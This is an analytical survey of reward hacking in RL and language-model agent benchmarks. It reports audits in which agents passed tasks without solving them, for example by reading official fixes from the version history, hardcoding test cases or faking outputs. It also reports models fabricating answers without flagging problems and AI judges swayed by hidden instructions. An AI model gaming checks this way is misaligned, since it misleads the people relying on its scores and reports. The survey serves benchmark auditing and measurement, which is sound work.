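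The reruns suggest that MOORE's large lead over SM came mostly from the change in rewards, but they don't show that SM is better. The two methods were less than 2 points apart with V2, and on MT50, the full set of 50 tasks, MOORE was slightly ahead with V1 and slightly behind with V2. PaCo also scored about 12 points below its published figure on MT10, even with the easier rewards, so details of the code may matter too.

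McLean and colleagues think V2 is easier because its rewards are on a similar scale in every task. With V1, the network that predicts future rewards made much larger errors. Differences in reward scale caused similar trouble in Atari, so DQN's designers clipped the rewards. The effect also depends on the learning method. MAML, a method meant to adapt quickly to new tasks, did about equally well with both versions. RL², another such method, did much worse with V1, probably because it receives the raw rewards as part of its input.

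Some researchers knew about the change years earlier. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) explained in an appendix that its baseline scores differed from those in the original Meta-World paper because the maintainers had rewritten many of the rewards. Other researchers still mixed the versions. The new release lets users choose either set of rewards by name, but some old results may be impossible to check. McLean and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published scores of a fourth method, PCGrad, probably because its developers used a version of Meta-World that is no longer available.

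## How often can tasks for language-model agents be passed without being solved?

Benchmarks for language-model agents contain hundreds of unrelated tasks, so designers have to write a separate checker for nearly every one. A typical task consists of a written instruction, a sandboxed (isolated) computer on which the agent can run commands, and the checker, a program that inspects the agent's work at the end and usually returns pass or fail. The benchmark score is the share of tasks passed. When developers use the same kind of task for RL, the checker's result is also the reward. A checker that accepts bad work therefore inflates the score and, in RL, trains the model to produce more of it.

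SWE-bench takes its tasks from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The checker then runs tests that the agent can't see. Some failed before the fix and should now pass, and the others passed before and should still pass. The reference solution, or gold patch, is the fix that the project's developers adopted. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that engineers screened for OpenAI, and SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor with 731 public tasks.

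### One audit of terminal tasks, counted twice

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports that models passed 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks, or 16 percent, without solving them. The researchers told three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) to attempt this. The models saw the instructions but not the checkers' code. They passed in 4,848 runs, and a language-model judge classified 75 percent of these as hacks and the rest as honest solutions. The researchers checked the first 49 hacked tasks by hand and found no false positives.

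*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860, or 22 percent. This figure and the previous one are almost certainly different counts of one experiment, because both papers use the same three models and report the same 4,848 passing runs and 3,632 hacks, and several researchers worked on both.

Both papers list 238 hackable tasks from SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks. The counts differ only for the Terminal-Bench family of suites, where the total rose from 85 to 171. For the widely used Terminal-Bench 2.0, the count rose from 13 of 89 tasks to 47. The suites overlap and both papers removed duplicates, so the most likely explanation is that they assigned shared tasks differently. Until someone reconciles the counts, 16 to 22 percent is a fair summary for the five suites,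 but the figure for Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone is very uncertain.

The rate also depends on the attacker. Zeng and colleagues later told Gemini 3.1 Pro and two newer models to cheat on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, with three attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded at least once on 87 percent of the tasks, compared with 37 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Opus 5 could also read the checker's code, it succeeded on every task. The sample included only tasks that a weaker model could solve, so it was not random, but Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro faced the same tasks.

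Many of these checkers test for a sign of success instead of the result. One task was to write a script that diagnoses failing disks from their data. An agent wrote a script that guessed each disk's health from its file name, and the checker accepted it. Fixing one such loophole may not be enough, because a task can have several. Another task, which involved setting up a virtual display, had three.

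### Ten benchmarks and 219 flaws

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a tool for auditing whole benchmarks. BenchJack directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's evaluation code, look for eight kinds of flaw and build an exploit that works on as many tasks as possible. The exploit must run through the official scoring program and use only the information and actions available to a model under test. BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, and its exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any task.

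Two kinds of flaw most often let agents pass tasks without solving them. One was poor isolation, where the agent can alter the environment in which the checker runs, and the other was misplaced trust, where the checker relies on a report that the agent could have changed. In other cases, designers left the answers within the agent's reach or let the checker run the agent's code without protection. The remaining kinds were loose text matching, gaps in the scoring logic, unnecessarily broad permissions, and AI judges that can be influenced by instructions hidden in an answer.

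The 219 flaws cannot be turned into a rate of tasks that can be passed without being solved. Most of them affect either one task or every task in a benchmark, so a benchmark with a single flaw can be easier to cheat on than one with twenty. Shared flaws also explain why BenchJack's results look so much worse than those of the terminal audit. An attacker who has read the scoring code can find a flaw that lets it pass all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks without solving them, but an agent that sees only its own task may never notice that flaw.

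### Checking exploits against the correct fix

A model that is told to cheat may solve the task anyway. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked for this on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, was given the bug report, the tests that a fix had to pass and the first 30 lines of the gold patch. It proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan compared each passing patch with the gold patch, first line by line and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs, and counted a task as hackable only if the two behaved differently.

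Sonnet 4 passed 14 tasks, but in three of them its only passing patches were the correct fix. Excluding those three lowers the rate of tasks passed without being solved from 28.6 to 22.4 percent. The problem of counting correct fixes as exploits was much larger when Rajan hid the gold patch from a newer attacker, Sonnet 5.5. Of its 91 passing "exploits" over three runs, 28 were the correct fix.

| Attacker | Tasks where a passing patch behaves differently from the gold patch | Tasks where it differs on an input stated in the bug report |
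|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5 without the gold patch, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

A patch can differ from the gold patch and still be a valid fix, so the right-hand column is the stricter estimate. The rate for the same 49 tasks ranges from 8 to 58 percent, depending on the attacker and the definition. The tasks also come from only two of the 12 projects in SWE-bench, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate for the whole benchmark.

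Newer benchmarks vary widely in how many of their tasks can be passed without being solved. Rajan had Sonnet 5.5 try to do this on each task, usually once with access to the tests and once without. It succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, which engineers had just spent 404 hours repairing. In one, it replaced a general query rewriter with a table of the 16 queries in the tests. It also succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE, whose designers wrote the tasks from scratch; 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1; and 1 of 67 in a set of scientific tasks.

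### Wrong fixes that passed

Agents that are trying to solve the task can also pass with incorrect work. *TestJack* (2026) examined 4,487 passing runs from five coding benchmarks. For each run, the TestJack tool wrote new tests for requirements that the patch might violate, and kept only the tests that the reference solution passed. According to Rajan, 34.4 percent of the runs failed such a test. DeepSWE supplied 2,848 of the runs, and 43.5 percent of those failed, which implies a failure rate of about 19 percent across the other four benchmarks.

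Rajan's own audit of DeepSWE confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 passes by leading models, or 0.9 percent. The underlying findings of the two audits may be much the same, even though their results look irreconcilable. In Rajan's audit, 542 patches (40 percent) behaved differently from the reference solution on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two AI reviewers both classified 47 of these as wrong. A stricter AI review then confirmed 12 as wrong, classified 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided.

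Most of the gap probably comes from whether every departure from the reference solution counts as a failure. A rate near 40 percent is too high if many of the departures are harmless details. But 0.9 percent is too low, because a patch had to fail three reviews to be counted and because Rajan had already set aside the tasks that the earlier attack showed to be hackable. No person labeled the cases, so it's hard to say where the true rate falls between the two figures.

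Wrong fixes also end up in training data. In three public training sets, Rajan checked patches that had passed their tests and judged 6.9 percent of 873 to be wrong in SWE-smith, 5.4 percent of 485 in R2E-Gym and 2.3 percent of 384 in Open-SWE-Traces. Many wrong fixes are merely incomplete, which is not evidence that the agent meant to cheat.

### Checkers that reject correct work

Checkers also fail agents that have solved the task. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, which it chose because its o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4 percent of these tasks had faults in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible. In 35.5 percent, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In 18.8 percent, the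 tests checked for features missing from the description.

The 59.4 percent is not a rate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed. The 82 faulty tasks are 16 percent of the full 500, and the unaudited tasks may contain more. Choosing tasks this way also mostly reveals checkers that reject correct work, while *TestJack*'s choice of passing runs can only reveal checkers that accept wrong work. (Wang and colleagues cite OpenAI's audit as evidence that the tests accept incorrect solutions, but it found the opposite.)

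OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for closer review. AI investigators supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks (27 percent) to be broken, and engineers judged 249 (34 percent) to be. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. A post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes a separate audit of the full set that found 15 to 24 percent of tasks unsolvable.

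OpenAI's 30 percent includes both kinds of error. The engineers identified tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and the AI investigators did so in 4.1 percent. The other main faults were overly strict tests and incomplete or misleading descriptions.

The two errors push a score in opposite directions. Suppose an agent truly solves a share s of the tasks, and the checker rejects a share f of its correct solutions and accepts a share a of its wrong ones. Then

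$$\text{score} = s(1 - f) + (1 - s)\,a$$

Suppose an agent solves 60 percent of its tasks, and the checker rejects 20 percent of correct solutions and accepts 10 percent of incorrect ones. The agent scores 52 percent, which is too low. If the checker instead accepts 30 percent of incorrect solutions, the score rises to 60 percent and matches the true solve rate, even though the checker now gives the wrong verdict on 24 percent of the tasks. An accurate overall score can therefore hide a poor checker, and an agent trained with RL on those tasks would still learn from every wrong verdict.

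The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, at least 10 points of the top score come from broken tasks. Lenient tests may account for many of those points. Models may also have memorized some fixes. OpenAI found that models from three companies could recite details of SWE-bench Verified fixes, though it saw much less of this with SWE-Bench Pro. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

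### Hackable and hacked

A hackable task distorts a score only if an agent hacks it in an ordinary run. Rajan looked for signs of this in the results of 134 systems on SWE-bench Verified. Their pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of the same rated difficulty. But this is weak evidence of cheating, because tasks that are easy to hack are often easy to solve as well, and most of the gap disappears when the hackable tasks are compared with other tasks that Sonnet 5.5 was able to pass.

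*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), by Luo, Luu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, offers more direct evidence. It examines 3,810 passing runs from 29 combinations of model and benchmark, in which the agents had ordinary instructions. AI judges confirmed an exploit only if the record of the run showed a way around the task, a deliberate choice to use it and a connection to the grade. Two of the researchers also labeled 39 runs. They agreed with each other on 31, and the judges agreed with them on all 31.

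The paper's figures add up to 196 confirmed exploits among 3,391 passed tasks (6 percent), counting each task once per model and benchmark. The rate was much higher in SWE-Bench Pro, where 138 of 458 passes (30 percent) involved an exploit, than in the other four benchmarks together, where 58 of 2,933 did (2 percent). The overall rate rises to 9 percent if it includes passes that the judges considered unearned but couldn't show to be deliberate.

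Two models appear both in this study and in Zeng and colleagues' attacks, so their behavior with and without an instruction to cheat can be compared:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded by cheating, when told to cheat | Attempts with a confirmed exploit in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 4.5% (4 of 89) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 12.4% (11 of 89) |

The comparison is rough because the ordinary runs used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which probably had fewer loopholes to exploit after its maintainers repaired faults from version 2.0. Even so, the fifteenfold gap for Opus 5 is a good reason not to treat the 70 percent that is hackable as the rate of hacking in ordinary runs.

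### Planted loopholes

In an ordinary benchmark, it's hard to know how many loopholes an agent noticed and left alone. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, therefore planted loopholes in text games such as Wordle. The 12 models they tested could access files that might include the answer or a bug in the game's code. A program, rather than a judge, recorded any use of the loophole. On average, the models used a loophole in 17.2 percent of three-game trials, with rates ranging from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast.

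In a separate experiment with five models, hacking generally became more common as the games got harder. This is a problem for benchmark designers, who need hard tasks to tell the best models apart. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one of the eight, an agent has to complete a list of tasks, but the file describing one task is empty and the checker tests only the format of the answers. The agent exploits this setting if it makes up an answer without reporting the problem. Every leading model they tested exploited most of the eight settings at least some of the time. They also compared four pairs of models before and after RL training in reasoning, and the later model exploited the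 settings at a rate 32 to 170 percent higher.

These figures describe what models do when a loophole is easy to find, so they are poor estimates for ordinary benchmarks. Hacking rates may depend heavily on how visible the loophole is. Luo and colleagues at Scale AI cite results from METR, which evaluates AI models, in which OpenAI's o3 hacked 30.4 percent of its runs on one suite, RE-Bench, and 0.7 percent on another, HCAST. One possible reason for the difference is that the agents could see the scoring function in RE-Bench.

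### How much exploits inflate a score

The highest rates of confirmed exploits come from SWE-Bench Pro, where agents often read the official fix in the project's version history, which the sandbox still contained. A developer working on the original bug could not have done this, because the fix did not exist yet. These are Luo and colleagues' results for four models that had one attempt at each task:

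| Model | Tasks | Passed | Passed with a confirmed exploit | Passed without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 71 | 33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 0 | 96 |

Fable 5 leads Fable 5.1 in raw score, 74 percent to 51 percent. When only passes without a confirmed exploit count, Fable 5.1 leads, 46 percent to 19 percent. The order of the two OpenAI models also reverses. Luo and colleagues did not hold access to the internet or the version history constant, so they don't attribute the drop in exploits to better-behaved models. The newer models may have had fewer chances to look up the answer.

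Discarding every exploited pass can understate an agent's ability, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks without the exploit. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, describes an audit by Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. The audit found that in 63 percent of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the fix from the version history or the web. Those runs contributed about 55 points to its score of 87.1 percent. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell by 14 points, to 73.0 percent. The model could therefore probably have earned about three-quarters of those 55 points without looking up the fix, although it may have remembered some fixes from training.

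## How often do scores diverge from the intended task?

The cases in Atari, MuJoCo, Procgen and the other suites show that scores diverge from the intended task, but not how often. The frequency depends a great deal on what one counts.

### Episodes, agents, environments and results

Of the 24 agents that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained, three on each of eight Atari games, one learned the blinking-cubes trick in Q\*bert. That single trick produces all of these rates:

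| What one counts | Affected | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Test episodes of that agent | 8 of 30 | 27% |
| Agents trained on Q\*bert | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Agents trained on any of the games | 1 of 24 | 4% |
| Games | 1 of 8 | 13% |
| Main conclusions of the paper | 0 of 1 | 0% |

The most useful rate depends on who is using it. Someone monitoring an agent wants the share of its episodes that go wrong, and someone comparing methods wants the share of trained agents that go wrong. The designer of a benchmark suite needs to know how many of its environments have a fault. A reader of research papers mostly cares how many published results fail because of such a fault.

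The rates also change differently as research accumulates. Suppose each training run in some environment has a 5 percent chance of finding a loophole. The chance that at least one of 45 runs finds it is

$$1 - 0.95^{45} \approx 0.90$$

The share of agents that use the loophole stays at 5 percent, but the environment will almost certainly be listed as exploited. A popular suite will therefore look worse than an obscure one with the same faults.

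Even the most robust method lost more than half its performance in 10 of 15 altered Atari games, and models could pass 22 percent of terminal tasks by cheating. These are two of the better-known rates, but they are shares of environments, not estimates of how many published scores are wrong.

### What is on Krakovna's list

Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind keeps the best-known collection of cases. It had 30 entries in April 2018, and two years later Krakovna and colleagues wrote that such behaviors "are common" and put the total at around 60. A copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, which fall into these groups:

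| Where the case arose | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games, using the game's own points | 7 | Q\*bert (twice), Video Pinball |
| Atari games, using a reward learned from human feedback | 4 | Hero, Private Eye |
| OpenAI Gym robots | 2 | HalfCheetah, an arm that pushes a block |
| Other shared benchmarks and public contests | 4 | CoastRunners, Google Research Football |
| One-off research tasks, programs and games | 45 | A pancake-tossing robot, a homemade Roomba controller |

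Only 17 entries (27 percent) involve a shared benchmark, and the agent was pursuing the benchmark's own reward in only 13 of those. Some of the classifications are debatable. For example, one agent exploited errors in its own learned simulation of a shooting game, and this entry counts as a one-off because the errors were in the simulation rather than the game.

Several of the 13 are clear exploits. In Video Pinball, an agent moved the ball next to a high-scoring switch without using the flippers, then nudged the table to keep the ball rolling over the switch. Go-Explore found a sequence of moves in Montezuma's Revenge that let it stay in the treasure room and collect points without limit. The Gym arm was supposed to slide a block to a target, but it moved the table instead. An agent playing football kicked the ball out of play so that the goalkeeper had to throw it in, which left the goal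 open.

Other examples on the list are weaker. The reappearing key in Montezuma's Revenge was probably an ordinary feature of the game, according to the list itself. The agent that repeatedly killed the same enemy in Elevator Action got only a small reward for it.

About half of the 45 one-off entries come from evolutionary search or artificial-life simulations, some of them decades old. In one, a program that evolves bug fixes deleted the file of correct answers and then output nothing, so its output matched the missing file. Such cases show that optimization finds loopholes, but they are weak evidence about RL benchmarks.

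### Why the list gives no rate

The list can't show how often scores diverge from the intended task, because nobody records the training runs in which nothing odd happened. The entries also vary in scope. One covers four separate tricks from the hide-and-seek experiment, while two come from the same Q\*bert paper. Another describes a general tendency of planning methods to exploit errors in their learned models.

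The list also draws unevenly on its sources. Fourteen entries come from a single 2018 survey of digital evolution by Lehman and colleagues, and ten more credit the writer Gwern Branwen. A few researchers reported their own cases, including Nathan Lambert, who worked on the cartwheeling HalfCheetah. Recent attention had brought in a number of new submissions, according to a comment under the forum post *Specification gaming examples in AI*, so the list's growth partly reflects publicity.

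People are more likely to notice a case if it looks absurd, and 28 of the 62 entries link to a video or picture. Anyone watching a cheetah do cartwheels can see that something is wrong, but a Pong agent that follows the opponent's paddle looks like a good player. Faults that lower scores are rarely as memorable, and the list omits the Asterix bug that scrambled the scores of very good agents. Krakovna also leaves out behavior that is merely suboptimal, and puts cases like CoinRun in a separate list of misgeneralized goals.

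The list can still give a minimum for the share of environments affected. It includes exploits of the game's own scoring in four of the 57 games in the usual Atari set (Montezuma's Revenge, Q\*bert, Road Runner and Video Pinball), or 7 percent. Adding Kangaroo and Pong, whose problems Delfosse and colleagues described in 2024, raises this to 11 percent. The games did not change, so the increase came entirely from closer examination.

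### The exception or the rule?

Irpan, then a robotics researcher at Google, wrote in 2018 that "reward hacking is the exception," which is nearly the opposite of "common." Irpan argued that an agent much more often gets stuck in a poor local optimum because it explored too little or too much. The evidence includes the HalfCheetah that moved along on its back and a failed run on Reacher, a task in which a two-segment arm must touch a target. In that run, the network's random starting weights produced extreme forces, so the arm spun at high speed. To learn anything better, the agent would have had to take several quite different actions in a row, and it never did in this run.

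The two views conflict less than they seem to, because sixty cases over several decades is a lot but could easily be a tiny share of all training runs. Irpan's judgment is about training runs, including the many that nobody publishes, and is based on his own experience rather than a count.

The same essay also gives reason to think that many exploits go unrecorded. It retells three stories from other researchers and notes that they are secondhand. In one, an agent learned to leave the room immediately, because that ended the episode and avoided the risk of more negative reward. In another, a robot arm that had to reach a point above a table hit the table so hard that the table fell over and the target landed next to the arm. In the third, a robot hand that was meant to hammer in a nail punched it in instead. After the designers rewarded it for picking up the hammer, it threw the hammer at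 the nail. The researchers presumably fixed these rewards and moved on, as Popov and colleagues did with the flipped brick.

Publication changes the proportions. A poor local optimum usually gives a low score, which a researcher will try to improve before publishing, but an exploit gives a high one. Suppose that 3 percent of trained agents find an exploit and that the exploit outscores honest play. If every researcher trains ten agents and publishes the best, the share of published results that rest on an exploit is

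$$1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 26\%$$

So Irpan could be right that exploits are rare among training runs, even if they are fairly common among published records. This calculation assumes that nobody watches the winning agent. Reporting the average of all ten agents would help, although a single enormous score can dominate an average, as happened in Q\*bert.

### The 21.3 percent estimate

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, made the most direct attempt to measure how often scores diverge from the intended task. They collected 15,247 episodes from agents trained with five algorithms (PPO, SAC, DQN, A3C and Rainbow) in 15 environments: five Atari games, four MuJoCo robot tasks, three grid mazes and three environments they built to elicit reward hacking. Three experts labeled 2,156 of the episodes and judged that 21.3 percent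 of those contained reward hacking.

The rate was highest in the Atari games, at 28.7 percent, and lowest for the MuJoCo robots, at 16.2 percent. Among the algorithms, it ranged from 17.8 percent for SAC to 26.4 percent for A3C. The experts rated 82 percent of the hacks as low to medium in severity and fewer than 4 percent as critical.

An episode counts as hacked if the agent earns reward without achieving the "true objective", so the number of hacked episodes depends on how the researchers defined that objective. Three RL researchers and two people from industry proposed objectives for each environment and rated them over three rounds until at least 80 percent agreed. For the MuJoCo robots, the true objective was energy efficiency.

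Wasted energy is a strange sign of reward hacking. A HalfCheetah that sprints at full power does what its designers intended, but it could be counted as hacking because it wastes energy. Some of the 16.2 percent may therefore be agents that did the intended task well.

The Atari objective, "game completion", has a similar problem. Two of the five games, Space Invaders and Asteroids, have no ending because new waves keep coming. The experts agreed closely (their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.847), but this shows only that they applied the definition consistently, not that it matches the designers' intentions.

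The three purpose-built environments do not appear to have inflated the overall rate, even though they were designed as traps. If Atari was the highest group, agents hacked less in these environments than in games such as Pong and Breakout. If the labeled episodes were spread evenly over the 15 environments, the combined hacking rate for the mazes and traps was about 18.5 percent. Either the traps worked badly or the experts used a very broad standard for Atari.

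It is also unclear which episodes the rate describes. Five algorithms, 15 environments and ten training runs of each combination would make 750 runs, or about 20 episodes per run. But Shihab and colleagues report that hacking emerges between episodes 200 and 800, so the runs must have been much longer. The episodes are presumably a sample, but the researchers don't say how they chose it or how they chose the 2,156 episodes that went to the experts. A sample taken late in training would contain more hacking than one taken early. The researchers even call the 2,156 "non-hacking episodes" when describing one of their comparison methods.

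The other 13,091 episodes, 86 percent of the total, have no expert labels. They were counted as hacked if at least three of six automatic detectors flagged them. Including them raised the rate for the whole set to 23.7 percent. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that this method is circular and treat the result as exploratory, so it shouldn't be taken to confirm the 21.3 percent.

Their own controlled experiment is a further reason to distrust any single rate. In 600 training runs on five custom environments, they varied how well the reward matched the true objective, how often the agent received reward and how complex the reward was. Hacking was 31.2 percent less frequent when the reward matched the objective well and 18.7 percent less frequent when rewards came often. If environment design matters this much, an overall rate mostly reflects which environments the researchers included.

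Shihab, Akter and Sharma revised the paper in January 2026 and retitled it *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. The new abstract keeps the 15 environments, five algorithms and 2,156 labeled episodes, but mentions neither the 15,247 episodes nor any rate of hacking. It describes a different detection method, which makes controlled changes to test whether a score depends on something irrelevant, such as a physics bug. Yet the accuracy figures are identical to those for the six detectors in the original, and the abstract doesn't explain why. The 21.3 percent hacking rate is best cited as a figure from the 2025 version that applies to one set of episodes under one definition.

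### Why a detector does worse when hacking is rare

In both versions, the detector has a precision of 78.4 percent and a recall of 81.7 percent. Precision is the share of flagged episodes that are actually hacked, and recall is the share of hacked episodes that the detector flags. Precision depends heavily on how common hacking is, so it may be higher or lower in other settings.

Take 10,000 episodes with hacking at 21.3 percent, so that 2,130 are hacked and 7,870 are clean. The detector catches 81.7 percent of the hacked ones, or 1,740. If those are 78.4 percent of all flags, there are about 2,220 flags, of which 480 are false. The false-alarm rate is therefore

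$$\frac{480}{7{,}870} \approx 6.1\%$$

Now suppose the same detector, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, examines sets of 10,000 episodes in which hacking is rarer:

| Episodes hacked | Hacks caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.3% | 1,740 | 480 | 78% |
| 5% | 409 | 579 | 41% |
| 2% | 163 | 597 | 21% |
| 0.5% | 41 | 606 | 6% |

When 2 percent of episodes involve hacking, only about one in five flagged episodes actually involves it. Using the share of flagged episodes as the hacking rate would give 7.6 percent, nearly four times the true rate.

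Raising the detector's threshold helps only somewhat. Shihab and colleagues estimate that it would increase precision to 85 to 90 percent but reduce recall to 65 to 70 percent. At the midpoints of these ranges, the false-alarm rate falls to about 2.6 percent. If the rate of hacking were 2 percent, about one flag in three would be correct, and the detector would miss about a third of the hacks.

The false-alarm rate may also vary between sets of agents. One of the six detectors sets its threshold to flag the most unusual tenth of its training episodes, whether or not any of them is hacked. Another flags scores far outside the usual range, which would catch the Q\*bert trick but also a legitimate breakthrough. Requiring several detectors to agree reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. A detector like this is useful for choosing which episodes a person should watch, but it can't measure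 how common hacking is unless someone also checks the episodes it flagged and a sample of those it didn't.

### What a census of published results would need

For a reader of research papers, the most useful rate would be the share of published results that fail because the score diverged from the task. Nobody appears to have measured it. The number of results to check is not the main obstacle. To estimate a rate near p with a margin of error e, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, a random sample needs

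$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

If about 20 percent of scores diverge from the intended task, estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence takes a sample of 246 results. If the true rate is nearer 2 percent, a 5-point margin is too wide to be useful, and a 1-point margin takes 753 results.

The formula assumes that results are independent, but benchmark scores aren't, because a bug in one game can affect every paper that uses that game. If the sample has five results from each environment and the correlation between them is 0.3, the required sample size grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3, or 2.2, so the census would need 541 results instead of 246.

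The researchers would need to sample from a complete list of results, such as every comparison on a named suite at the main conferences in one year, because starting from suspicious scores would repeat the problem with Krakovna's list. Before looking at any agent, they would need to write down the intended task for each environment, preferably with its designers' help, to avoid another dispute like the one over energy efficiency. They would also need to decide whether to count an agent's score in one game as a result, or a claim that one method beats another.

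Watching the agents would reveal cartwheels and endless loops, but detecting shortcuts would also require testing each agent in altered environments, such as Pong with a motionless opponent. These tests require either the trained policy or enough code and computing power to train it again, and for many papers neither will be available.

Missing agents could easily cause more uncertainty than the size of the sample. Suppose researchers sample 246 results and can't obtain a working agent for 74 of them (30 percent). Of the 172 they can test, 34 diverge, which is 20 percent. If none of the missing results diverge, the rate in the full sample is 14 percent, and if all of them do, it is 44 percent. The missing results are unlikely to be typical, since researchers who release their agents may also be the ones who examined them carefully.

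## Which checks catch which faults?

A team with a new high score can check it without knowing how common divergence is in general. The eight checks here are ordered roughly by the effort they take, from arithmetic on the reward formula to an automated search for exploits.

### Reading the reward formula against test cases

The team lists a few behaviors that anyone could rank, works out the score each would earn, and checks whether the scores put them in the same order. This takes an hour or two and no computing. It would have caught the CARLA leaderboard formula that gave bad drivers a higher score for stopping early, and it shows that a Humanoid earns about 5,000 points for standing still.

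In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) turned this kind of reading into eight "sanity checks" and applied them to 19 publications on RL for driving. They examined ten of these in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing information.

| Sanity check | What counts as failing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, such as staying in the lane's center, and not only for outcomes | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping; none of the 8 studied in detail showed it was safe |
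| Preference order | A clearly worse drive earns more than a better one | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | The reward favors driving at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 |
| Learnable loopholes | A trained agent's bad habit earns extra reward | One mild case |
| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out an outcome that matters | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
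| Trial-and-error design | Designers tuned the reward until the agent behaved well | 8 of the 8 that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward or the episode rules | 9 of 10 |

Failing any of the first four indicates a fault in the reward, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

The preference check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. The paper that introduced CARLA used the reward

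$$r = d + 0.05\,v - 2\,(s + o) - 0.00002\,c$$

where each letter stands for a change since the previous step: d in the distance covered in meters, v in speed in kilometers per hour, s and o in the shares of the car on the sidewalk and in the opposite lane, and c in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. Knox and colleagues assume a route of 1 kilometer and a crash at 60 kilometers per hour that leaves the car entirely in the other lane:

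$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{crash halfway} &= 500 + 3 - 2 - 0.00002 \approx 501 \\
\text{stay parked} &= 0 \\
\text{arrive safely} &= 1000 + 3 = 1003
\end{aligned}
$$

An agent that can reach the destination still earns the most by doing so, but an agent that crashes on every trip earns more than one that never leaves its parking space. A collision penalty just over 501 would put the crashing agent below the parked one on this route. That penalty would be too small on a route twice as long, where driving halfway before crashing would earn about 1,000.

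Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed this comparison scored the crash higher. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where crashing matters less, so excluding it gives a fairer count of six of eight.

The two rewards that passed both failed the next check, which asks how often a car may crash before staying parked becomes the better choice. One of them, for crossing an intersection, gives −10.1 for a crash, −1 for waiting until time runs out and 0.8 for getting across. If p is the share of crossings that succeed, driving and waiting are equally good when

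$$-1 = 0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p), \qquad p \approx 0.835$$

This reward therefore favors driving even if almost one crossing in six ends in a crash. The other reward, the most cautious of the nine, still tolerates a crash about every kilometer, which is some 2,000 times the rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers. (Their appendix prints a return of −516 for that reward's crash, which omits a term for the car's speed. With the term included the return is about −2,342, and that figure does lead to their published result.)

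A heavy crash penalty might teach an untrained policy never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value.

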